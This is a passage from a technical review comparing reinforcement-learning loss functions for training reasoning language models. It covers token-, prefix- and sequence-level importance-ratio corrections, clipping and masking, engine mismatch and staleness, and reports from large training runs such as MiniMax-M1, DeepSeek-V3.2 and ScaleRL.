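Qi and colleagues think truncation is harmful because it falls mostly on rare tokens. The arithmetic supports this. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a ratio above 3 is possible only for a token with a rollout probability below one third. For example, a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 has a ratio of 5, and a cap of 3 removes 40 per cent of its weight. Yu and colleagues also found that a fixed cap introduces more bias than their variable cap on tokens the model is unsure about. But the effect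 depends on the cap's level, and a cap of 5, which Qi and colleagues used in their large runs, would leave the token in this example unchanged.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that BF16 training of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with truncation diverged in both runs, and that switching to FP16 made it stable. Truncation was therefore not enough to stabilize BF16 training. Whether it did harm is unknown, because there was no BF16 run with the ratio uncapped.

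### Where to measure the trust region from

MiniRL measures policy change from the old policy as recomputed by the training engine, whereas Qi and colleagues measure it from the rollout policy. When they switched DPPO to the recomputed policy and changed nothing else, the gap between the training and rollout engines grew and training collapsed. Their minimal mask also failed after this switch. The error bounds support their choice, since the divergence in those bounds is between the training policy and the rollout policy. Using the rollout policy also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate saves about 25 per cent of training compute.

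Zheng and colleagues nevertheless trained a much larger model stably with the recomputed policy. Their successful off-policy runs all used replay, and R3 brings the two reference policies closer. Each of their updates also averaged over 1,024 answers rather than the stability test's 128, which made it less noisy. They did not try the rollout policy as a reference, and Qi and colleagues did not include MiniRL in their large runs, so no experiment compares the two references at that scale.

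Which reference works better probably depends on the type of limit. In the VeXact study, ratio clipping failed with either reference. When the ratio is measured from the rollout policy, mismatch alone can push rare tokens past the clipping limit. If one engine gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.002, the ratio is 2, but the probabilities differ by only 0.001. DPPO ignores such a small difference but still counts a large mismatch on a common token. The rollout policy may therefore be the better reference for a divergence limit but not for ratio clipping.

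### Whether stability is a fair test of the approximation

Zheng and colleagues take their results as support for the first-order account, because training benefits from changes that preserve the approximation and suffers from those that break it. They define stable training as steady improvement in reward and test scores together with smooth changes in measures such as entropy, so a model that has stopped learning does not count as stable.

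However, the validity of the approximation did not by itself determine whether training was stable. Dividing by length breaks the approximation but did not destabilise training. The unclipped loss in the stability test has exactly the surrogate's gradient, yet training with it collapsed. With one update per batch, essentially the same loss, apart from the cap of 5, was the best one Zheng and colleagues tested. The two experiments differed in how far the policy moved from its data, as well as in the model and batch size.

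Clipping biases the surrogate's gradient by removing terms from it, but it keeps the policy in the region where the approximation is accurate. A loss that matches the formula can still let the policy leave that region. A collapse alone therefore does not show whether the gradient was biased or the policy left the region.

Final scores do not distinguish them either. Zheng and colleagues found that on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peaks once they were stable, even though replay changed the policy being optimised in the off-policy runs. Three models fine-tuned on different teachers' answers also ended with similar scores. If such different runs reach similar scores, a modest bias in the loss could easily go unnoticed.

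Zheng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues tracked reward, entropy and the gap between the engines. They did not check the surrogate gain against fresh answers, or its gradient against a low-noise estimate of the exact one, either of which would have tested the approximation more directly. Their experiments are good evidence about which losses stay stable over long training. Their strongest support for the first-order account is that training with a large mismatch failed without the ratio, as the account specifically predicted.

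## Comparisons of token-level, prefix-level and sequence-level correction

GRPO, MiniRL and DPPO correct each token with its own importance ratio, which ignores how the policy has changed over the rest of the answer. Other methods combine the ratios of all tokens up to the current one or across the whole answer. Correcting for more of the answer reduces the bias but usually makes the gradient noisier.

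### Four ratios and their variance

An off-policy correction multiplies the gradient for token $t$, $A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, by a weight. The table shows four weights, what each leaves uncorrected when the only reward is a score for the whole answer, and the variance of each in an example with 10,000-token answers.

| Ratio | Weight on token $t$ | Left uncorrected | Variance |
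|---|---|---|---:|
| Token | $r_t$ | prefix and continuation | 0.0004 |
| Prefix | $\prod_{j\le t}r_j$ | continuation | up to 54 |
| Whole answer | $W=\prod_{j}r_j$ | nothing | 54 |
| Geometric mean | $s=W^{1/\lvert y\rvert}$ | almost everything | 0.00000004 |

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formulas for these variances by assuming that the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed. If each log-ratio has standard deviation $\sigma$, a product of $n$ ratios has variance $e^{n\sigma^2}-1$. The example uses $\sigma=0.02$, so a typical token has become about 2 per cent more or less likely.

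The variance of the whole-answer ratio grows exponentially with length. The last column below estimates how many equally weighted answers would be as informative as 1,024 answers weighted by this ratio. It uses a standard formula, 1,024 divided by one plus the variance.

| Tokens per answer | Variance of $W$ | Effective number of answers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 686 |
| 5,000 | 6.4 | 139 |
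| 10,000 | 54 | 19 |
| 20,000 | 2,980 | 0.3 |

At 20,000 tokens, a batch of 1,024 answers carries less information than a single on-policy answer. Real token ratios are not independent, so these figures show only how quickly the problem can grow. The prefix ratio is much less noisy early in the answer, with a variance of 0.04 at token 100.

### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which uses the geometric mean. It maximises

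$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big],\qquad s_i=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's clipping keeps or drops a whole answer. In an unclipped answer, every token's gradient is weighted by $s_iA_i/|y_i|$, whereas GRPO would use $r_tA_i/|y_i|$. The two losses have the same gradient when the current and old policies are equal, so GSPO keeps GRPO's division by length. This division changes the direction of the update even on-policy.

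The Qwen team's main argument for GSPO is that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the whole answer. They also object that GRPO samples only one token from each next-token distribution, so its token-level ratio cannot correct that distribution and only adds noise. A single sample makes the correction noisy but not biased, because training averages over many answers. The token ratio corrects the choice of the next token on average, and the team later defended it as part of a first-order approximation.

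GSPO's ratio is inexact because taking the root removes most of the correction. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the answer is 2.72 times as likely under the new policy. An exact correction would multiply the answer's weight by 2.72, but GSPO multiplies it by 1.001. Zheng, Liu and colleagues take the root to reduce variance and to keep answers of different lengths in the same numerical range. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out in *ReSPO* that the size of the error depends on length. For a 100-token answer with the same whole-answer ratio of 2.72, GSPO would multiply the weight by 1.01.

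GSPO's usual clipping limits for the sequence-level weight $s_i$ are 0.9997 and 1.0004. Since the weights are so close to 1, GSPO works mainly by deciding which answers to drop. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing $s_i$ while keeping the sequence-level clipping. The reward curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped.

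The same limits allow the whole-answer ratio to change more when the answer is longer. An upper limit of 1.0004 lets it reach about 1.5 for a 1,000-token answer and about 55 for a 10,000-token one. GSPO also affects how long answers become, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to control this effect.

An average over the answer can also hide large changes within it. If the first half of an answer has become seven times more likely and the second half seven times less likely, $s$ is exactly 1. Cai and colleagues object that GSPO then updates tokens in the middle of the answer as if the policy had not changed. They also point out that dropping an answer discards tokens whose own probabilities have barely changed.

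### The prefix ratio and the CTPO proof

CTPO, Zhang and colleagues' prefix-ratio method, uses clipping limits that widen with token position $t$ because the ratio varies more at later tokens. It clips the logarithm of the ratio at $-0.025\sqrt t$ and $0.05\sqrt t$, so the ratio can range from 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100 and from about 0.11 to 87 at token 8,000. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the clipping rate was near zero for early tokens but reached 20 per cent for late ones. With the widening limits, it was about 5 to 10 per cent throughout.

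The proof that the prefix ratio is unbiased does not carry over to CTPO's training, which uses the reward of the complete answer, because the continuation still comes from the rollout policy $\mu$. The two-token example, in which "aa" earns the reward and the probability of "a" has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, shows how much error remains. Without a baseline, the estimated slopes of the expected reward are:

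| Ratio | Weights on the two tokens | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---:|
| Token | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Prefix | 1.2 and 1.44 | 1.1 |
| Whole answer | 1.44 and 1.44 | 1.2 |

The true slope is 1.2, so the prefix ratio removes only half of the token ratio's error. It fully corrects the second token. The remaining error comes from the first token, whose sampled rewards reflect the old policy's 50 per cent chance of finishing with another "a" rather than the current policy's 60 per cent.

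The proof would apply if a second network estimated each token's advantage under the current policy, but CTPO, like GRPO, does not use one. It also keeps GRPO's divisions by answer length and standard deviation, so its gradient would not be exact even on-policy. The estimator in the proof differentiates only the probability of token $t$ and treats the earlier ratios as constants, but the printed formula does not show whether the software does the same. If the software differentiated the whole prefix product instead, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would receive 1,000 gradient terms and the last token only one. Cai and colleagues explicitly mark the constant part in their loss.

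### Truncating or rejecting whole answers

The whole-answer ratio can still be useful if its extreme values are limited. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) turned to sequence-level corrections after four GRPO runs collapsed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, using 1,024 answers per step. The gradient suddenly became very large in both the on-policy and off-policy runs, and the usual fixes did not help. They later revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

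*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes the correction options in verl, a widely used training library. Sequence-level truncation replaces $W$ with $\min(W,C)$, where the cap $C$ is typically between 2 and 10. Sequence-level rejection drops the answer if $W$ exceeds $C$. Li recommends truncation for moderate mismatch and rejection when answers with extreme ratios are probably garbage.

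Both methods introduce bias that grows with answer length. The next table continues the example with $\sigma=0.02$ and uses $C=2$. An exact correction would keep all of the total weight, which is the average of $W$.

| Tokens per answer | Answers with $W>2$ | Weight kept by truncation | Weight kept by rejection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 8% | 94% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 43% | 26% |

At 10,000 tokens, rejection removes only 9 per cent of the answers, but these carry 74 per cent of the weight. They are the answers the new policy favours most. Long answers therefore have too little influence in a batch of mixed lengths. Li calls this the length trap and warns that it can teach a model to avoid long reasoning.

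Li proposes rejecting answers by the geometric mean of their token ratios, typically keeping those between 0.999 and 1.001, and giving the accepted answers no whole-answer weight. This treats all lengths equally if every token drifts by the same amount. But when the ratios vary randomly around 1, they average out better in long answers. In the example, the rule would reject about 13 per cent of 1,000-token answers and almost no 10,000-token ones, which reverses the length bias.

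Chen and colleagues' method, ReSPO, replaces the cap with a smooth function of $W$ that differs for above-average and below-average answers. They object that importance weighting gives too little weight to good answers that the policy has become less likely to produce, which are the ones that most need reinforcing. For example, a correct answer that has become a hundred times less likely gets a hundredth of the usual weight. ReSPO keeps a substantial weight for such answers and gives little weight to a bad answer whose probability has moved far in either direction.

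The exact gradient of the expected reward contains that factor of one hundredth, so ReSPO deliberately departs from the exact gradient. Even so, ReSPO had a higher late-stage training score than every clipped baseline in all six settings tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Exact weighting corrects the gradient for one update, but it may not be the best way to learn from a batch over many updates.

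### Trust region masking

Trust region masking, from Li and colleagues, drops an entire answer if the KL divergence between the rollout policy's and training policy's full next-token distributions exceeds a limit $\delta$ at any position. Tokens in the remaining answers keep their ordinary token ratios. The method divides the summed gradient by the original number of answers, so dropping some of them makes the step smaller.

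A long answer has more chances to exceed $\delta$, which is the same for every length. If each token independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so, the mask accepts 90 per cent of 1,000-token answers, 37 per cent of 10,000-token ones and 14 per cent of 20,000-token ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose masks based on averages. The simplest accepts an answer if the average of $|r_t-1|$ over its tokens is below a limit between 0.03 and 0.10. They note that this mask mildly favours long answers, because averages over more tokens vary less.

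Masking cannot restore the guarantee from the error bounds once some context breaks the divergence limit, because dropping answers doesn't bring the two policies closer together. Li and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the masked surrogate is close to the full one, since the rejected answers tend to have the largest ratios. They therefore give masking two more modest roles: testing whether the limit seems to hold and keeping destructive answers out of the gradient. They suggest watching for acceptance rates below 70 per cent.

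One experiment compared masking with PPO clipping on Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on maths problems with groups of 16 answers and tested on AIME 2025. Adding clipping to token ratios made training less stable, widened the gap between the engines and lowered the score. Training was stable with a mask on either the maximum divergence ($\delta=0.05$) or the average divergence (0.001). When these limits were doubled to 0.1 and 0.002, each mask failed on its own, but the two together worked.

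Li and colleagues show these results only as curves. The results are good evidence that dropping answers can stabilise this setup, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The theory requires control of the maximum divergence, yet a mask on the average worked as well. The successful limit of 0.05 was also 500 times the value in the numerical example, and the error bounds already guaranteed nothing at that smaller value. Since doubling a limit made a successful run fail, a different clipping range might also have changed the result for PPO.

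### Mixing the levels

Trust region masking is a hybrid, because it selects whole answers but weights individual tokens. For long answers, Li recommends a similar combination, which applies a filter on the geometric mean and then uses truncated token ratios. The best correction in the VeXact study was also a hybrid.

Other hybrids change the ratio itself. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines the token ratio with GSPO's, and *HISPO* (2026) divides an answer into segments based on the model's entropy. Both object that GSPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* adds that this obscures which tokens deserve credit. But a token ratio measures how much a token's probability has changed, not how much the token helped. If every token has the same advantage, no choice of ratio identifies which step made the answer right. Zheng, Liu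 and colleagues offer a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the sequence-level ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. With equal advantages, it has the same gradient as GSPO.

Cai and colleagues combine the prefix ratio with GSPO's root. Their method, TAPO, uses

$$\Big(\prod_{j\le t}r_j\Big)^{1/t}$$

with clipping limits that narrow from 0.2 either side of 1 at the first token to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at the last. The narrowing follows $1/\sqrt t$. A limit of $c/\sqrt t$ on the root is nearly the same as a limit of $c\sqrt t$ on the logarithm of the product, so TAPO and CTPO have closely related clipping rules. They differ mainly in the weight of the tokens that pass. Late in an answer, TAPO's weights are almost exactly 1, while CTPO's can range from about a tenth to nearly a hundred.

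### Head-to-head results

Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. With the same compute, GSPO had higher training accuracy and better scores on AIME 2024 and two programming tests. They report these results as curves, without final scores. Only GRPO needed routing replay to train properly. They explain that a change of experts can greatly alter one token's probability but has little effect on the average over an answer.

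GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Another possible reason is that GSPO's narrow clipping limits kept the policy closer to its data.

The CTPO and TAPO papers each include a comparison with both methods. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 40,000 maths problems with a Python interpreter, allowing up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens and made eight updates per batch. They tested ten existing algorithms on Qwen3-8B-Base, which makes their study the broadest of these comparisons. Each row of the table gives average scores on four tests. RIPO is a token-level method with a different clipping rule, by the same lead author as TAPO.

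| Model and task | GRPO | GSPO | RIPO | Prefix-based method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, maths with tools | 43.2 | 47.7 | – | 51.4 (CTPO) |
| Qwen3-14B, maths with tools | 54.6 | 55.5 | – | 58.8 (CTPO) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, maths | 11.1 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 (TAPO) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 24.2 | 24.6 | 28.3 | 29.5 (TAPO) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, maths | 27.7 | 35.1 | 40.5 | 41.0 (TAPO) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, programming | 52.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.6 (TAPO) |

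The prefix-based methods scored highest in every row, and GSPO always beat GRPO. But RIPO, which corrects only at the token level, came within 1.4 points of TAPO in every row. DPPO, the token-level method of Qi and colleagues, also beat GSPO on maths with the 8-billion-parameter model (39.0 against 35.1) and roughly matched it on programming. In these tests, the rule for limiting updates therefore mattered more than whether the correction was applied to tokens, prefixes or whole answers.

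Experiments that changed one component at a time also suggest that CTPO's advantage over GSPO comes from its clipping rule. When Zhang and colleagues gave CTPO fixed clipping limits on the 14-billion-parameter model, its average fell from 58.8 to 55.7, almost the same as GSPO's 55.5. The prefix ratio alone therefore brought no clear gain over GSPO. Most of the difference between the two versions of CTPO came from AIME 2025, where the score fell from 65.0 to 55.5, equivalent to about three of the test's 30 problems.

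Cai and colleagues found that training with the raw prefix product was highly unstable, and that removing extreme ratios did not prevent collapse. CTPO trained stably with the same product, possibly because its clipping limits widen for later tokens. TAPO collapsed without clipping. It became unstable with a fixed limit of 0.2, and it learned slowly and lost entropy quickly with GSPO's limits throughout. Neither study tested its clipping rule without the importance weight. That test would show whether the prefix correction does anything beyond deciding which tokens to clip.

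### Which differences could come from tuning

The clipping range is the hardest setting to compare fairly, because suitable values for GRPO and GSPO differ by a factor of several hundred. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tuned GRPO's range carefully, whereas Cai and colleagues ran all ten baselines with default settings. GSPO's lead over GRPO in the table ranges from 0.4 to 7.4 points, which suggests the lead depends heavily on the setup.

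The largest of these leads looks especially sensitive to settings. DAPO keeps GRPO's token ratio but clips increases and decreases in probability at different limits and changes how it samples problems. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 34.6 on maths, half a point below GSPO, and 54.3 on programming, slightly above GSPO. Changes unrelated to sequence-level correction can therefore produce a similar gain.

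Cai and colleagues also tested the best checkpoint from each run, which favours methods that collapse after a good start. GRPO and GSPO both collapsed, so this probably understates TAPO's advantage over them. TAPO's 0.5-point lead over RIPO on maths is weak evidence by itself, but TAPO was ahead in all four comparisons, so it may have a small but real benefit.

Answer length and the number of updates per batch could also change the ranking, because the ratios differ more as either increases. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that methods that suppress extreme samples by clipping or masking can still collapse in longer runs. A fairer test would tune each method's limits with the same budget, repeat the runs with different random seeds and continue well past the point where the baselines fail.

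## Reports from large training runs

Most controlled experiments on the surrogate used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models describe their losses in technical reports. They usually give a reason for each change but seldom report a test of it. The reports are therefore better evidence of what has worked at scale than of why it worked.

### MiniMax-M1 and CISPO

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 GPUs. In MiniMax's early experiments, GRPO failed to produce long reasoning, and the company traced the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in the base model. The first update pushed their probability ratios past the clipping limit, so they contributed nothing to later updates on the same batch. Raising the upper limit helped less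 than MiniMax had hoped, because its setup made 16 rounds of updates per batch.

MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps every token and caps its ratio at $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\operatorname{sg}\big[\min(r_{i,t},\,C)\big]\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big]$$

As in MiniRL, the software treats the ratio inside $\operatorname{sg}$ as a constant. With a cap of 5, a token in a good answer gets a weight of 3 if its ratio has risen to 3, and 5 if its ratio has risen to 8. PPO with a limit of 1.2 would give the token no gradient in either case.

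CISPO limits each token's weight but not how far the policy can move. Training with capped losses and no trust region collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test, but that test used a much smaller model, so its result may not apply to MiniMax's run. MiniMax compared the losses on Qwen2.5-32B-base, not on M1, and found that CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps.

Separately, the mismatch between engines stopped M1's reward from rising, a problem MiniMax had not seen in smaller dense models. MiniMax compared the engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer, which computes a score for each possible token. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision (FP32) raised the correlation between the engines' token probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99, and the reward then rose.

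MiniMax also had to adjust its optimiser, AdamW, which computes weight updates by dividing each gradient by its typical recent size plus a small constant. Most of M1's gradients were below $10^{-14}$. With a common default constant of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-14}$ produces an update about a million times too small, so MiniMax lowered the constant to $10^{-15}$.

### DeepSeek-V3.2

For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek kept GRPO's token ratios, clipping and division by answer length, but stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. It made several updates per batch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes four further changes.

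The first corrects the KL penalty by multiplying GRPO's estimate $k_3$ by the token ratio $r_t$. This matters even on-policy, where $r_t$ is 1, because the software also differentiates the ratio. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta(r_t\,k_3)=-r_t\log\rho\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

which is the intended penalty for one token. It avoids the very large factors that $k_3$ alone produces when the policy makes a token much rarer than the reference does. DeepSeek calls the corrected gradient unbiased, but like other per-token penalties in the loss, it ignores a token's effect on later tokens. In some subjects, including maths, DeepSeek got better results with a weak penalty or none.

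The second change masks an entire answer if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}>\delta$$

The probabilities $\mu$ come from the inference engine, so the test covers both mismatch and staleness. The left side is minus the logarithm of the geometric-mean ratio that GSPO uses. The rule therefore drops a bad answer once the policy has become much less likely to write it. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The rule resembles the minimal mask that prevented collapse in the stability test of Qi and colleagues, but because it averages over tokens, it can miss a large fall in the probability of a few tokens in a long answer.

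The other two changes make the training engine reuse selections made during generation. DeepSeek has reused the inference engine's choice of experts, as in R3, since its V3-0324 model. It also records which tokens were available to the sampler. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of $p$. If the excluded tokens hold 1 per cent of the probability at every position, an uncorrected training engine gives each sampled token a ratio of 0.99, and the ratio for a 1,000-token sequence is about 0.00004. Restricting the training policy to the same tokens removes this error.

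DeepSeek calls fixed routing crucial and reports that masking stabilised some otherwise unstable runs, but it gives no figures for either claim. It continued to use GRPO for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. According to the V4 model card, DeepSeek then merged the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates text and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to that text.

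### ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing such choices, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter dense model. They fitted a curve to the success rate $P$ on held-out maths problems after an amount of compute $C$:

$$P(C)=P_0+\frac{P_\infty-P_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$P_0$ is the starting rate, $P_\infty$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit separates changes that speed up learning from those that raise the ceiling. The uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, is about 0.02.

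The first experiments each changed one part of a loss resembling GRPO. Computing the output layer in FP32 raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO and GSPO both had much higher ceilings than DAPO. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all gave similar results, even though the first option changes the objective.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Nearly every version reached the same performance ceiling to within 0.02. Going back to DAPO's loss slowed learning, lowering the fitted learning curve's exponent $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the FP32 output layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it hurt Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. Several parts of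 the recipe probably fix the same problem, so each looks more valuable when added to a weak baseline than when removed from a strong one. MiniMax's large gain from FP32 may therefore partly reflect the other parts of its loss.

The losses also differed in how much tuning they needed. CISPO worked equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8, while DAPO's ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit. GSPO needed limits about ten times wider than its developers had used, and several runs diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter runs but not for Scout. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their code and found none.

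In some cases, training became unstable as more answers hit the length limit. With 768 answers per update, runs typically became unstable when the limit cut off 10 to 15 per cent of answers. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning with a phrase that prompts the model to answer, and it kept the share of cut-off answers below 5 per cent for most of training. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second.

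### Answers written by several versions of the model

ScaleRL uses PipelineRL, an asynchronous method. After each update, the GPUs that generate answers load the new weights and continue their unfinished answers. Khatri and colleagues found that this needed much less compute than alternating between generating answers and making eight updates, partly because the GPUs spent less time idle and the answers came from more recent weights.

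*KnitTrans* (2026) defines a token's staleness as the number of updates between the model version that generated it and the version being trained, and gives the whole answer the staleness of its oldest token. For example, suppose version 100 starts a 24,000-token answer, and new weights arrive after 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, so versions 101 and 102 generate the rest. If the answer is then used to update version 105, its three parts are 5, 4 and 3 updates old, and the answer's staleness is 5. In the paper's tests, with the same control on staleness, data were about one update staler on average when generation and training ran on separate GPUs than when they shared GPUs.

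The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a way to keep long answers whose opening tokens are stale. Upstage, the model's developer, masks the stale tokens and trains on the rest if a large enough share of the answer is fresh. With a limit of 4 updates, this would mask the first 8,000 tokens of the example. Stale tokens always come at the beginning of an answer, where the surrogate is least reliable, but masking them means the model learns less about how to start the problems that need the longest answers.

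For fresh tokens, Upstage divides the current probability by the one recorded during generation, so it doesn't need to store old versions of the weights. It drops any token whose ratio is too far above or below 1, whatever the sign of the advantage. Upstage chose token ratios over GSPO's because different versions of the model may have written different parts of an answer. That is a good reason to control each part separately, since an average over the answer can obscure an opening written by an old version. A whole-answer ratio is still valid, because the product of the recorded probabilities is the probability with which the changing model wrote the answer.

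Systems also differ in how they treat the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens, when new weights arrive during generation. Upstage recomputes the cache with the new weights. PipelineRL, as Khatri and colleagues used it, keeps the old cache, so the new weights compute later tokens partly from keys and values that the old weights produced. No single version of the model would give exactly those token probabilities, which is another reason to record them during generation.

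Asynchronous training can also skew the first batches towards short answers, which finish first. Upstage therefore generates several batches of answers before the first update, sorts them by length and fills each batch from the full range of lengths. Among answers of similar length, it uses the stalest first, before they become too old.

The largest of these runs trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), fully asynchronous training on about 10,500 GPUs produced more than 100 million answers in four weeks, and the model's abilities were still improving with more compute. Asynchronous training can work at this scale, but one successful run is not enough to determine how much staleness hurt the model's performance.

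### How much staleness training tolerates

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the staleness of the data in GRPO training. On-policy training was stable, but as staleness increased, entropy fell faster, clipping removed more tokens, and training eventually collapsed. They argue that bad answers dominated the update, partly because the model wrote longer answers to hard problems, and that clipping blocked updates from rare tokens in good answers, which would have kept entropy up.

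BAPO adjusts the clipping limits for each update. It raises the upper limit to admit more tokens from good answers and raises the lower limit to exclude more from bad ones, until good answers supply a chosen share of the loss. It did better than GRPO at the different levels of staleness tested. The exact gradient of the expected reward does not require any fixed balance between good and bad answers, so BAPO gives up some gradient accuracy for stability.

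Other studies varied or fixed the age of the data in updates, with very different outcomes:

| Study | Method | Oldest data | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GRPO | 3 or 15 | 14 or 25 points below training on fresh data |
| Khatri and colleagues | GRPO-like loss, PipelineRL | 4 or 8 | both equally good |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | score centering | 63 | failed alone, but worked on one of two tasks with truncated importance sampling |
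| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) | no importance ratio | 7 to 127 | accuracy between 46.3 and 46.6 throughout |

The lag at which performance falls varies between setups. GRPO lost 14 points with data up to three updates old in one setup, while a similar loss function tolerated data up to eight updates old in another. One reason is that how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, runs with more updates per batch also used fewer answers per update, which made the updates noisier.

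A correction can also appear to work because it slows learning. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that truncation and their own token weighting shrink the gradients, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as a lower learning rate and keeps the policy closer to its data. Some methods slow learning deliberately, such as VCPO, which Li, Zhou and Lan describe as scaling the learning rate by the effective number of answers in the batch. To separate a correction's own effect from that of slower learning, a study would have to compare it with an uncorrected run at a suitably lower learning rate.

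### Answers from a different model

*Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger gap between the model that generates the answers and the model being trained. Because generation often accounts for about 80 per cent of the cost of training, the study used Qwen3-1.7B-Base to generate answers for training Qwen3-8B-Base. The KL divergence between two such models is often ten times as large as the divergence caused by asynchronous training or low-precision generation.

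Jackpot accepts each token with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\lambda\,\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)$$

and masks the rest. Suppose the small model gives "a" and "b" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With $\lambda=1$, Jackpot accepts half of the "a" tokens and all of the "b" tokens. Among the accepted tokens, the shares are 0.43 and 0.57, closer to the large model's probabilities, and only 30 per cent of the tokens are lost. A larger $\lambda$ brings the shares closer still but rejects more tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule gets closer in KL divergence for the same acceptance rate. The method also reweights the accepted tokens and trains the small model to imitate the large one, so that the gap does not widen.

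Training collapsed both without a correction and with truncated importance sampling. With Jackpot, the large model performed about as well as in on-policy training for up to 300 updates. But Jackpot's rule, like a token ratio, corrects only the choice of the next token, because rejected tokens stay in the text.

### Where developers agree and differ

The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a loss without importance ratios, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses. For each answer, it minimises

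$$\Big(R-\bar R-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean reward and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss resists change. At first the log-ratio is zero, and the update has the same direction as REINFORCE. The push on an answer weakens as its probability changes and stops when the log-ratio reaches $(R-\bar R)/\tau$. The paper proves that a close variant comes near the best possible reward under certain conditions. The proof relies on regularly replacing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the current policy, as both Kimi models did.

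| System | Loss | Unit of correction | Staleness | Against mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | token | 16 rounds per batch | FP32 output layer |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | modified GRPO | token, with a mask on whole bad answers | several updates per batch | recorded experts and sampling choices |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | token | up to 8 updates | FP32 output layer |
| Solar Open 2 | token ratio with two-sided mask | token | maximum age for each token | recorded token IDs and probabilities |
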